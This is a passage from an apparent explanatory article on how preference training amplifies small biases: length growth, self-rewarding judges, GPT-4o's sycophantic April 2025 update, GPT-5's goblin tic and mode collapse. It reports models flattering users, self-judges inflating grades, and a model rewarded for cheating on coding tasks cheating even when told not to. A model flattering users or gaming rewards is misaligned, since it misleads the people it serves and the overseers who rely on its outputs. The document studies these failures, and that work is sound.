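Some of the extra length may have been useful. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9 to 20.4 percent. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and the later models had a larger advantage over the SFT baseline. The model became a better judge by one measure, as its agreement with human rankings of other answers rose from 78.7 to 81.7 percent of pairs. Better agreement evidently doesn't prevent a judge from driving up length. Yuan and colleagues say the link between length and estimated quality needs more study, and that they tried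 only one setting.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) calls this growth a "length explosion" and attributes it to the judge's preference for long answers. The researchers ran four rounds on the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3, with 5,000 prompts per round. To control length, they treated answers with similar grades as equally good, then used the shortest answer in the top group as the preferred one and the longest in the bottom group as the rejected one. They also ran the original self-rewarding method with the same control.

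| DPO rounds | Llama 2 70B, self-rewarding, no control | Llama 3 8B, self-rewarding, length control | Llama 3 8B, meta-rewarding, length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,092 | 1,943 | 1,943 |
| 1 | 1,552 | 1,983 | 1,949 |
| 2 | 2,552 | 1,940 | 2,001 |
| 3 | not run | 1,967 | 2,064 |
| 4 | not run | 2,005 | 2,003 |

When the researchers switched off the control only in the fourth meta-rewarding round, average answer length rose by 7 percent instead of falling by 3 percent. This growth was much slower than Yuan and colleagues saw, perhaps because the Llama 3 model started with answers almost twice as long.

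Answers can also grow longer for reasons other than the raters' tastes. In DPO, the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference acts as an implicit reward. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that this reward had little or no correlation with length on answers similar to the training data. On unfamiliar answers, length explained 30 to 46 percent of the reward's variation. A policy could therefore drift towards long answers even if its raters were neutral about length. Fresh comparisons should then help, because the problem lies in the implicit reward.

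The problem gets worse if the implicit reward is also used to choose the next round's training pairs. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the preferred answers in pairs chosen this way were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. With a length penalty, they were 21 characters shorter on average. According to the paper, without such a correction, each round reinforces the long answers preferred in the previous round.

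*AIPO* (2024) reports marked length growth when iterative DPO uses the model's own answers, and suggests another cause. These answers may be too similar to each other for DPO to learn from reliably, and the trained model then writes longer but less informative answers. If this is right, the growth depends partly on how developers choose the pairs, so a rise in length alone doesn't prove that raters like long answers.

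### Models that rate their own answers

When a model rates its own answers, training can also change the rater. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a model answered prompts, graded its answers, and compared pairs of its own gradings of the same answer to pick the more accurate one. Training then taught it to grade more like the winning gradings. At first, when the two grades differed, the model picked the higher grade 63 percent of the time. After one round of training, it did so 98 percent of the time.

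On the log-odds scale, this is a jump from about 0.5 to 3.7. The earlier calculations mostly kept the win probability fixed from round to round, so a taste that strengthened like this would spread much faster than those calculations predict. The model also became more likely to choose whichever grading came first. When two gradings gave the same grade, it chose the first 48 percent of the time before the training round and 88 percent afterwards.

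The average grade rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. Raising every grade by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged, but with so little room left at the top of the scale, the model became worse at telling good answers apart. The researchers trained it as a judge only in the first two rounds, and they report that the position bias limited further improvement in the third.

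Models acting as judges also tend to favour their own answers, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls self-preference bias. This bias doesn't necessarily grow when a model rates itself, because a general preference for its own answers cancels out if it wrote both, just as the bonus for lists does when both answers contain a list. Self-preference can still affect training if the judge favours whichever answer is more typical of its own style, or if some of the answers come from elsewhere.

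*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) describes a related problem in tasks with checkable answers, where a model rewarded itself instead of having its answers checked automatically. When it misjudged an answer, it usually rewarded a wrong one, and this tendency grew early in training. The loop arose when the rewards closely followed the model's confidence, especially its confidence in wrong answers. A method that weakened this link recovered about 96 percent of the accuracy achieved by training with checked answers. The experiment concerns correctness, so it gives only indirect evidence about style, but a judge that rewards whatever the policy already finds likely could similarly reinforce a habit such as writing lists.

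### Missing tests with human raters

No published experiment appears to have followed a slight bias of known size through many rounds with people as the raters. Models supplied the preferences in all the experiments above that tracked length or formatting over several rounds. In Yuan and colleagues' study, people compared the trained models' answers but did not choose the training pairs. A fixed model's preference for bold text does not change with exposure, as a person's might, and model preferences can be much stronger than human ones. These experiments are therefore weak evidence of how fast a human preference of 55:45 would grow.

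Nie and colleagues come closest to a long run with people, covering seven versions of Meta's social chatbots before launch and eight after. But their results can't show what effect a constant preference would have had, because there were restarts, the guidelines and data changed, and the win probability wasn't measured. Roe and colleagues' DPO runs can't show the effect of a slight preference either, because the newer model's answer always won.

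A direct test would use the same raters and prompts with a fixed reference in one set of runs and a moving reference in another. It would also need to measure the win probability in every round to show whether the raters' taste stayed the same. About 1,000 mixed pairs per round, in which only one of the two answers contains a list, are enough to detect a 55:45 preference. If lists appear in 10 percent of answers, researchers need about 5,600 random comparisons to get that many mixed pairs. At 50 percent they need 2,000, but at 98 percent they need more than 25,000.

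Ten rounds would therefore take at most about 250,000 comparisons for each set of runs, well below the 1.4 million that Meta collected for Llama 2. Researchers could measure the raters' taste with fewer judgments by using separate matched pairs, which would take 1,000 per round, or about 10,000 if the preference were 51:49.

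## Two cases in released models: flattery in GPT-4o and goblins in GPT-5

No developer has published a controlled test of that kind, but OpenAI has explained how two odd habits got into ChatGPT. One was flattery, which became so obvious in April 2025 that the company withdrew an update within days. The other was mentioning goblins, which became more common over several releases from November 2025. OpenAI traced this habit to its source the following spring.

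### The April 2025 update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time and had received five major updates since May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes these updates. Engineers test many small changes separately and combine the promising ones. They train a pre-trained base model first by supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people or existing models, then by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals.

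The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably added to the problem because they can favour agreeable answers. The model's memory of a user also increased flattery in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

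A change in weights can greatly increase the effect of a preference that users already had, even in a single round. Suppose the primary signal lowers the reward of a flattering answer by 0.2 and the users' signal raises it by 0.4. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total is −0.08, so training makes flattery rarer. With equal weights, the total is +0.10, so training makes it more common. If the policy flatters in 10 percent of its answers beforehand and β is 0.1, flattery falls to 5 percent with the first set of weights and rises to 23 percent with the second. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has published neither the weights nor the strength of its users' preference.

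### Tests that shared the users' taste

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, asked experts to try the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions on live traffic. The evaluations looked good and the users liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful. The one known internally as HH did best in the A/B test, where users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

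Choosing HH this way amounts to best-of-n selection among whole models, with users as the raters. If the candidates differ in how much they flatter, and users like flattery, the test will tend to pick a flattering one. The test was very unlikely to expose a bias that came from the users themselves, and the gold-model experiments have the same limitation.

Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some expert testers told the company that the model felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also found it too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, and it released the update because the signals from users were positive.

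The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

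### One overweighted signal or several rounds

OpenAI's explanation requires only one round of training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a similar internal finding, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. If each update started again from the base model, as OpenAI's general description suggests, the old model weights did not carry over either.

An earlier GPT-4o update was also flattering. In a post quoted by Fortune, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic. One of these was GG, the late-March release that OpenAI restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back further because GG had improved at mathematics, science and coding. Developers choose a whole model, so they may keep a flattering one for its other strengths.

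Flattery therefore probably rose over at least two updates. Compounding would produce that pattern, but so would two separate updates with similar rewards, if the second gave more weight to users' approval. Flattery could most plausibly have carried over through SFT examples written by existing models. OpenAI has not said whether GG wrote any of the examples for HH, and has not published a rate of flattery for either version. On this evidence, the better explanation is that one overweighted signal increased flattery in a product that already flattered too much.

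Training can also reduce sycophancy, evidently including any that GPT-5 inherited from earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal to discourage it. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early live tests, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paid users.

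Replacing the model did not end users' taste for flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users complained that the new model was cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. A developer that removes a trait its users like may have to keep resisting pressure to bring it back.

### A reward for creatures

The goblin case is more likely than the flattery case to be an example of compounding. Mentions of goblins increased over several releases, and OpenAI found a way the habit could have carried over from one model to the next.

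OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, but the increases did not seem very alarming at the time.

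Use of the words rose more with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles, whose system prompt asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

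OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers generated during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word, which makes them mixed pairs. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with either word higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit.

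That percentage is the share of datasets in which goblins had an advantage, not the probability that an answer with a goblin wins. A dataset with a tiny advantage counts as much as one with a huge advantage, so the size of the bonus is unknown. The comparison also doesn't establish why goblins scored well. Answers with goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the signal was meant to reward playfulness. Goblins may have scored well because they appeared in playful answers, much as lists can earn a bonus because they appear in careful ones.

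### Transfer to other conditions

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. In the idealised theory, the goblins should then have appeared only with that prompt, because the optimal policy for each prompt depends only on the rewards for that prompt. But actual models use the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt can change responses to others.

OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. For a rare word, this means nearly the same shift in log-odds. The absolute numbers can still be very different. For example, if goblins were 78 times rarer without the prompt, an increase from 2 to 6 mentions per 100 answers with it would correspond to an increase from roughly 3 to 8 per 10,000 answers without it.

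The goblins led to a more systematic study of this kind of transfer. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on answers written to include the word "Goblin", each time under one of 15 system prompts. They measured how often the word appeared under the training prompt and under others. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B with "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60.1 percent of answers under that prompt and in 50.5 percent under other prompts. When they trained with "Playful Mentor", which sounds much closer to Nerdy, the habit mostly did not transfer, and the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under others.

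Their explanation is that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it presents when no system prompt specifies another, and that this persona influences its behaviour under all prompts. Training under a prompt that produces a persona close to the default would therefore change behaviour under other prompts too. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from the default before any fine-tuning. Across four behaviours, the prompts that moved the activations further tended to keep the trained habit from spreading to other prompts. The average correlation between distance and containment was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

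Earlier training matters as well. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblins with no system prompt, and then again under a different prompt, the gap after the second stage was 4.8 points instead of 63.5. Some of that difference is expected, because the first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins without a system prompt. But the same first stage also made sycophancy spread more widely when they later trained the model on it under another prompt, reducing the gap from 20.7 to 7.4 points. One round of training may therefore affect how far habits from the next round spread, even when the two rounds teach unrelated habits.

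These runs trained the model to imitate examples full of goblins, which is a far stronger push than a reward that slightly favours them. The paper's one reinforcement learning experiment rewarded cheating on coding tasks. After training under a single prompt, the model cheated in 49.8 percent of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6 percent under a prompt that told it not to. Rewarded habits can therefore carry over to other prompts too, although earning full marks for cheating is probably a much stronger incentive than OpenAI's models had to mention goblins.

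### OpenAI's loop and what each round inherits

OpenAI describes the spread as a five-step loop. The table's right-hand column adds what each step could pass on to a later round.

| Step in the loop | What a later round can inherit |
|---|---|
| 1. Training rewards a playful style | The reward signal, if developers use it again |
| 2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a verbal tic | A bonus for the tic, for as long as that signal is in use |
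| 3. The tic appears more often in the model's training samples | The policy's weights, if training continues from them |
| 4. Developers use those samples for SFT | The examples, even if they discard the weights |
| 5. The model produces the tic more readily | A higher starting share, and a reference policy that already contains the tic |

The first three steps can all happen within one round. The fourth turns them into a loop because it lets the tic persist even when training starts over, as lists did in the earlier example when the SFT data came from the previous policy.

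OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", though it gives no count or share. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality. It still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality, as we would expect if it had learned the habit from inherited examples.

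But GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so its training may still have included the reward that favoured goblins. In that case, some of the rise could be new transfer from Nerdy training. To separate the effect of the reward from that of the examples, OpenAI would have to remove one and keep the other, and it has published no such run. After retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March, it both removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it could only add an instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this instruction bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

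### How far the goblins got

A rise of 175 percent multiplies a word's frequency by 2.75. For a rare word, this adds about 1.0 to the log-odds. In the running example, with β at 0.1, one round with a preference of only 52.5 to 47.5 would produce the same change. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, since the goblin reward applied to a small part of the training, but it suggests that the rise did not require a strong preference. The result was not extreme either. OpenAI has not published the starting rate, but if the word appeared in one answer in 10,000, it would need about nine such rises in a row to reach half of all answers.

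Evidence from outside OpenAI is consistent with a habit that was real but rare. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes a user's attempt, lasting about an hour, to get goblins out of the GPT-5 models, mostly without success. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once in ten attempts, and the three later models never did. The author took this as evidence against an origin in preference training, but the test was too weak to support that conclusion. Ten attempts will miss a habit with a 5 percent rate about 60 percent of the time, and a short question may not invite metaphors at all. The same post quotes Arena, the company that runs the public voting site, which had plotted creature words in its own traffic and confirmed the phenomenon. OpenAI remains the only source for the audit, the Nerdy percentages and the contents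 of the SFT data.

Before OpenAI published its findings, several observers guessed that a few human raters must have loved goblins. OpenAI did not confirm this. It attributed the goblins to a reward signal built to encourage a personality, but did not explain who or what supplied the judgments behind that signal. The case is therefore good evidence that a small bias in a reward can spread to other prompts, and fairly good evidence that it can pass between models, but it provides little evidence about whether the bias starts with people.

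Other developers have published less on this. The closest parallel is the rise in emojis across versions of Meta's social chatbots, which also persisted when training restarted from the same weights. A 2026 Anthropic report, quoted on Willison's weblog, examined conversations in which people asked Claude models for personal guidance. It found sycophantic behaviour in 38 percent of those about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships. These rates are probably much higher than any for goblins, but they cover a single period, so they cannot show whether sycophancy grew from one Claude model to the next.

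## Loss of diversity after preference training

As a bias toward goblins or flattery grows, a model's answers become less varied, which disadvantages the minority of raters who preferred something else. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, the model nearly always gives one of a few answers even though many others would be acceptable. Researchers broadly agree that chat models are often less varied than the base models they come from, but they disagree about how much of this loss comes from the raters, the training objective or the examples used for SFT.

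### Diversity within a prompt, across prompts and across models

The simplest test of variety is to ask a model the same question many times. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, picks Wednesday about 80 percent of the time when a user asks for a random weekday. When Google's Gemma-3 names a city, four cities make up 75 percent of its answers. Both models have low diversity within a prompt, meaning that their answers to the same question vary little. A model has low diversity across prompts if its answers to different questions resemble each other, such as by all containing a list. Diversity across models is low if different developers' models give the same answers.

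Models can lose diversity individually but still differ from one another. Suppose ten developers each train a model that always recommends one type of holiday. If five models recommend the mountains and five recommend the sea, a user who consults several of them can still get both suggestions. If all ten recommend the sea, the user will get the same suggestion from every model.

An early comparison by Kirk and colleagues, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), found that RLHF reduced diversity both within and across prompts when models wrote summaries, but made no meaningful difference when they followed general instructions, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026).

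*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that preference-trained models give very homogeneous answers across many model families and sizes. Shared rater tastes could contribute to this similarity, as could public reward models and SFT examples that several developers take from the same chatbot. But developers also pretrain on much the same web text, so similarity between their models is not by itself evidence of rater bias.

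### Why training does not reproduce a 60:40 split

Suppose raters prefer coffee to tea 60:40. A chatbot that suggested coffee 60 percent of the time would reflect this split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that standard RLHF generally doesn't produce such a chatbot, even if the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly.

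With no KL penalty, even a 51:49 preference for coffee makes the optimal policy suggest coffee every time. With a penalty, the result depends on β and on how often the reference policy already suggested coffee, because training multiplies the reference policy's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. The table applies this to the 60:40 preference, assuming the model suggests only coffee or tea.

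| Coffee in the reference policy | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |
| 20% | 27% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 86% | 99.6% |

Training reproduces the raters' split only when β is 1 and the reference policy is evenly divided. With the same reference policy and β at 0.1, the trained model suggests tea, the minority's preference, less than 2 percent of the time. The majority's preference can also be rare, as the top row shows. If the reference policy almost never suggests coffee, a strong penalty keeps it rare even though most raters prefer it.

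Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse", where the reference model gives one of two answers practically no probability and training can't restore it. To see how common this is, they drew two answers to each prompt from Llama 2 7B and from OPT-1.3B, an older open model, and compared the answers' probabilities. The reference model very often gave nearly all the probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is the cause, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so longer texts are usually far less probable.

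The measurement is therefore weak evidence that minority opinions vanish. Two long answers can both recommend tea and still differ in probability by a factor of millions because one contains an unusual phrase. To find out whether a model rarely recommends tea, researchers would have to add up the probabilities of all the answers that recommend it. Xiao and colleagues also cite a more relevant study of opinions by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that language models often put more than 99 percent of their probability on the dominant view.

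Even the one combination that reproduces the raters' split would stop doing so over repeated rounds if each round used the previous round's model as its reference. The first round raises coffee's share from 50 to 60 percent. The second raises it to 69 percent, the third to 77, and by the tenth it reaches 98, although the raters are still divided 60:40 and β is still 1.

### A penalty that matches the raters' proportions

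Xiao and colleagues asked which penalty would make the optimal policy reproduce the raters' proportions whatever the rewards are. They derived a differential equation that any such penalty must satisfy, and its solution is −ln π(y), apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. Training then maximises

Σ π(y) (R(y) − ln π(y))

The second part of the sum is the policy's entropy, a standard measure of how widely it spreads its probability. At the maximum, R(y) − ln π(y) is the same for every answer, so π(y) is proportional to exp(R(y)). A 60:40 preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln 1.5, which makes coffee 1.5 times as likely as tea and gives it a probability of 60 percent. The formula for π(y) contains no reference policy, so in theory another round with the same preferences would leave the split at 60:40.

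The method would not remove a rater bias. If raters slightly prefer one of two equally good answers, the policy will give that answer slightly more often, in the same proportion. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts without a single correct answer. On an arithmetic prompt, matching would make the model give a wrong sum 10 percent of the time if a tenth of raters chose it.

The plain version produced unnatural text. Nearly all strings of tokens are nonsense, and an entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over them. On OPT-1.3B, the method led to a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF (lower perplexity means more predictable text). Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy bonus only to answers with reasonably high probability under the reference model, and kept a KL-style penalty for the rest. The revised method thus uses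 the reference model again, mainly to filter out nonsense.

They tested this version on a public set of 112,000 comparisons. For pairs of answers to held-out prompts, they measured the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences, where zero is a perfect match. The divergence fell from 2.23 with standard RLHF to 1.57 with this version on Llama 2 7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. With the rewards on a different scale, the improvement on Llama was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33.

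Even the better results are far from matching the reward model's preferences, and they had side effects. In the Llama run that reached 1.57, the average answer was more than twice as long as with standard RLHF. The policy's entropy also fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so by this measure it became less varied overall while following those preferences more closely. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the policy on answers the reference model already favours.

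### Raters who prefer typical text

In the coffee example, the raters' preference is about drinks. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters also generally prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They base the idea on psychology experiments in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged statements as more truthful when they were easy to read.

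A base model's probabilities offer a rough measure of how typical a text is, because pretraining teaches the model to predict ordinary writing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues therefore write the reward as

R(y) = Q(y) + a ln π_ref(y)

where Q is the answer's real quality and a is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + a/β) × exp(Q(y)/β)

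When answers are equally good, the last factor cancels, and training raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than 1. Suppose the base model tells four equally funny jokes 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the time. If a equals β, the power is 2 and the shares become 53, 30, 13 and 3 percent. With a power of 6.7, the most typical joke gets 87 percent and the rarest almost disappears, even though neither is funnier.

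To measure a, the researchers used HelpSteer, a data set with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. The estimate of a was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07. The bias is clearly present in these ratings, but some of it may reflect quality, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity and clear writing may also be more predictable.

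Putting the estimate of 0.57 for a straight into the formula greatly overstates the push towards conventional text in long answers. With β at 0.1, this gives the power of 6.7 from the example. But the estimate is based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, the average is a hundredth of the total, so the matching power is only about 1.06. Still, if one of two such answers is more typical by 0.2 per token, its reward is higher by 0.11. That difference is similar to a 53:47 preference if the ratings are on the Bradley-Terry scale, and with β at 0.1 it roughly triples the answer's odds against the other.

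If raters keep the same idea of what is typical, each further round with a moving reference raises the power by 1, from 2 after the first round to 3 after the second and 4 after the third. By then, the most common of the four jokes has a 72 percent share.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. They reason that a model with mode collapse gives the most typical response to any request, which is a particular joke when the user asks for one but a varied set when the user asks for a distribution. That set may resemble what the base model learned. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed American states with probabilities, the distribution averaged over ten trials was close to how often the states appear in a large pretraining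 data set, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

The effect is easy to see in stories. Given an ordinary prompt and the opening words "Without a goodbye", a model wrote three stories in which a woman called Elara disappears from the home she shares with her partner. With the new prompt, its stories were about a friend's email, the last star going out and a disc jockey collapsing in a club.

On poems, stories and jokes, the method raised measured diversity in meaning to 1.6–2.1 times its level with ordinary prompts. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

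| Task | One answer per request | Several answers per request | Several answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for several jokes at once accounted for almost all the improvement in jokes, while the probabilities accounted for most of the improvement in poems and stories. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, and they lost less quality when the prompt was more complicated.

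The remedy could also matter for later rounds, since developers train new models on old models' outputs. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 mathematics questions, another model solved them, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller models on the results. Before fine-tuning, the smaller models averaged 32.8 percent on three mathematics benchmarks. After fine-tuning, they averaged 30.6 percent with questions written one at a time and 37.5 percent with questions from a version of the new method that asks for further batches within the same conversation.

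Because changing the prompt recovers so much variety, the training can't have erased it from the model's weights. But the same prompt would also help if the training objective or narrow SFT examples had suppressed the variety, so this result doesn't establish that raters' taste for typical text was the cause.

### Collapse from the training objective

GX-Chen and colleagues trace the loss of diversity to the objective that developers set for the algorithm to maximise. They argue that the best possible policy under this objective may concentrate on very few answers even when the raters are unbiased, the reward model is accurate and the optimisation is perfect.

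One reason diversity falls is that a weak penalty for departing from the reference policy greatly magnifies differences in reward. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. With the penalty's weight, β, at 0.001, a value the researchers describe as common, the optimal policy makes the better answer about 10^43 times as likely. At that setting, a difference in reward much too small for anyone to notice determines which answer the model gives.

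Another is that equal rewards do nothing to help rare answers. If two solutions to a mathematics problem are both correct and both earn a reward of 1, the optimal policy keeps them in the reference policy's proportions, whatever the value of β. A solution that was 15 times rarer than the other before training is still 15 times rarer afterwards. For a rare answer to catch up, it needs a higher reward, and the required difference is

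R(rare) − R(common) = β × ln(π_ref(common) / π_ref(rare))

In one simulation, the rare answer has a reward of 1 and the common one 0.75, and the reference policy makes the common one about 6.7 times as likely. The two become equally likely when β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference policy, is about 0.13. At higher values of β, the common answer remains more likely despite its lower reward.

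This explanation and typicality bias are more closely connected than the papers' emphasis suggests. In the formula for typical text, the sharpening depends on a/β. If raters have no preference for typical text, a is zero and equally good answers keep their original proportions. If β is large, even a definite preference has little effect. The raters' preferences create a difference in reward, and the objective determines how much it grows. Typicality bias is especially harmful to variety because it lowers the reward of answers that are already rare. Better raters would reduce this bias, but a weak penalty would still magnify any other difference in reward, including errors in the reward model.

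GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the rewards. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer and finds the answer above it that the reference policy makes most likely, called z. Every good answer y then receives the reward

R(z) + β (ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y))

Rarer answers get a larger bonus. Substituting this bonus into the formula for the optimal policy cancels π_ref(y) and makes all answers above the threshold equally likely, so a slight preference between two of them no longer has any effect. GX-Chen and colleagues report more diversity with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

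*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that maximising average reward pushes a policy towards collapse, and that a KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that a policy gains little by repeating itself.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula for the optimal policy to reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that every answer with a nonzero probability under the reference policy keeps a nonzero probability. But such an answer can still be 10^43 times less likely than another, which is too rare for any user to ever see it.

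Researchers disagree more substantially over whether a different penalty would help. GX-Chen and colleagues find that variety depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the sizes of the rewards, whichever direction of the KL divergence the developer uses. Xiao and colleagues prove that replacing the KL divergence with others from the same broad family doesn't stop the policy from inheriting the reference policy's imbalance. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), however, argue that researchers have overlooked such alternatives as a way to stop models from losing skills and solving fewer problems when given many attempts. GX-Chen's and Xiao's results describe the optimum, so another penalty could still make a difference when training stops before reaching it.

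### Where in training the variety disappears

Raters' taste for typical text can't be the whole explanation, because in Zhang, Yu and colleagues' measurements on poems, more than half of the diversity was lost before preference training began. They used Tulu 3, a series of open models that includes a checkpoint from each training stage. With ordinary prompts, diversity fell from 45.4 percent in the base model to 20.8 percent after SFT, before any preference training, and then to 10.8 percent after DPO. With their own prompt, it stayed at around 30 percent throughout.

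Karouzos and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models, in more detail. The Think line is trained to reason at length before answering, and the Instruct line is trained to answer directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A third line, RL-Zero, skips SFT and DPO. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each change as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

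| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of diversity came at SFT. Its 2.3 million SFT examples came from only two other models, which probably made them much alike. The Instruct figures are harder to interpret because its SFT began from the Think model, which had already lost diversity. Training on examples from a wider range of sources restored a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity across tasks. The −38 in the table is the loss that remained after that training, so the sharpest fall during Instruct's own training came at DPO.

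DPO therefore had very different effects on two models from the same family. Karouzos and colleagues think this is because the Think model had little variety left to remove. When the two answers in a pair are nearly the same, DPO can learn little from them, just as it can't learn a preference for lists from pairs in which both answers contain one. The preference data also differed between the lines, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting point. Both lines ended with about a third of the base model's diversity.

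Reinforcement learning restored a little variety in Think and removed a little more from Instruct. It used no KL penalty in either line. The theory predicts the most extreme concentration when there is no penalty, so the 93 percent for RL-Zero is surprising. But the theory describes training that reaches the optimum, and rewards for checkable tasks put little pressure on a model to change how it writes stories. RL-Zero's stories were about as good as the base model's, winning around half of their comparisons, whereas the Think and Instruct models won more than 97 percent. Some of RL-Zero's variety therefore remained because the training did little to change its stories.

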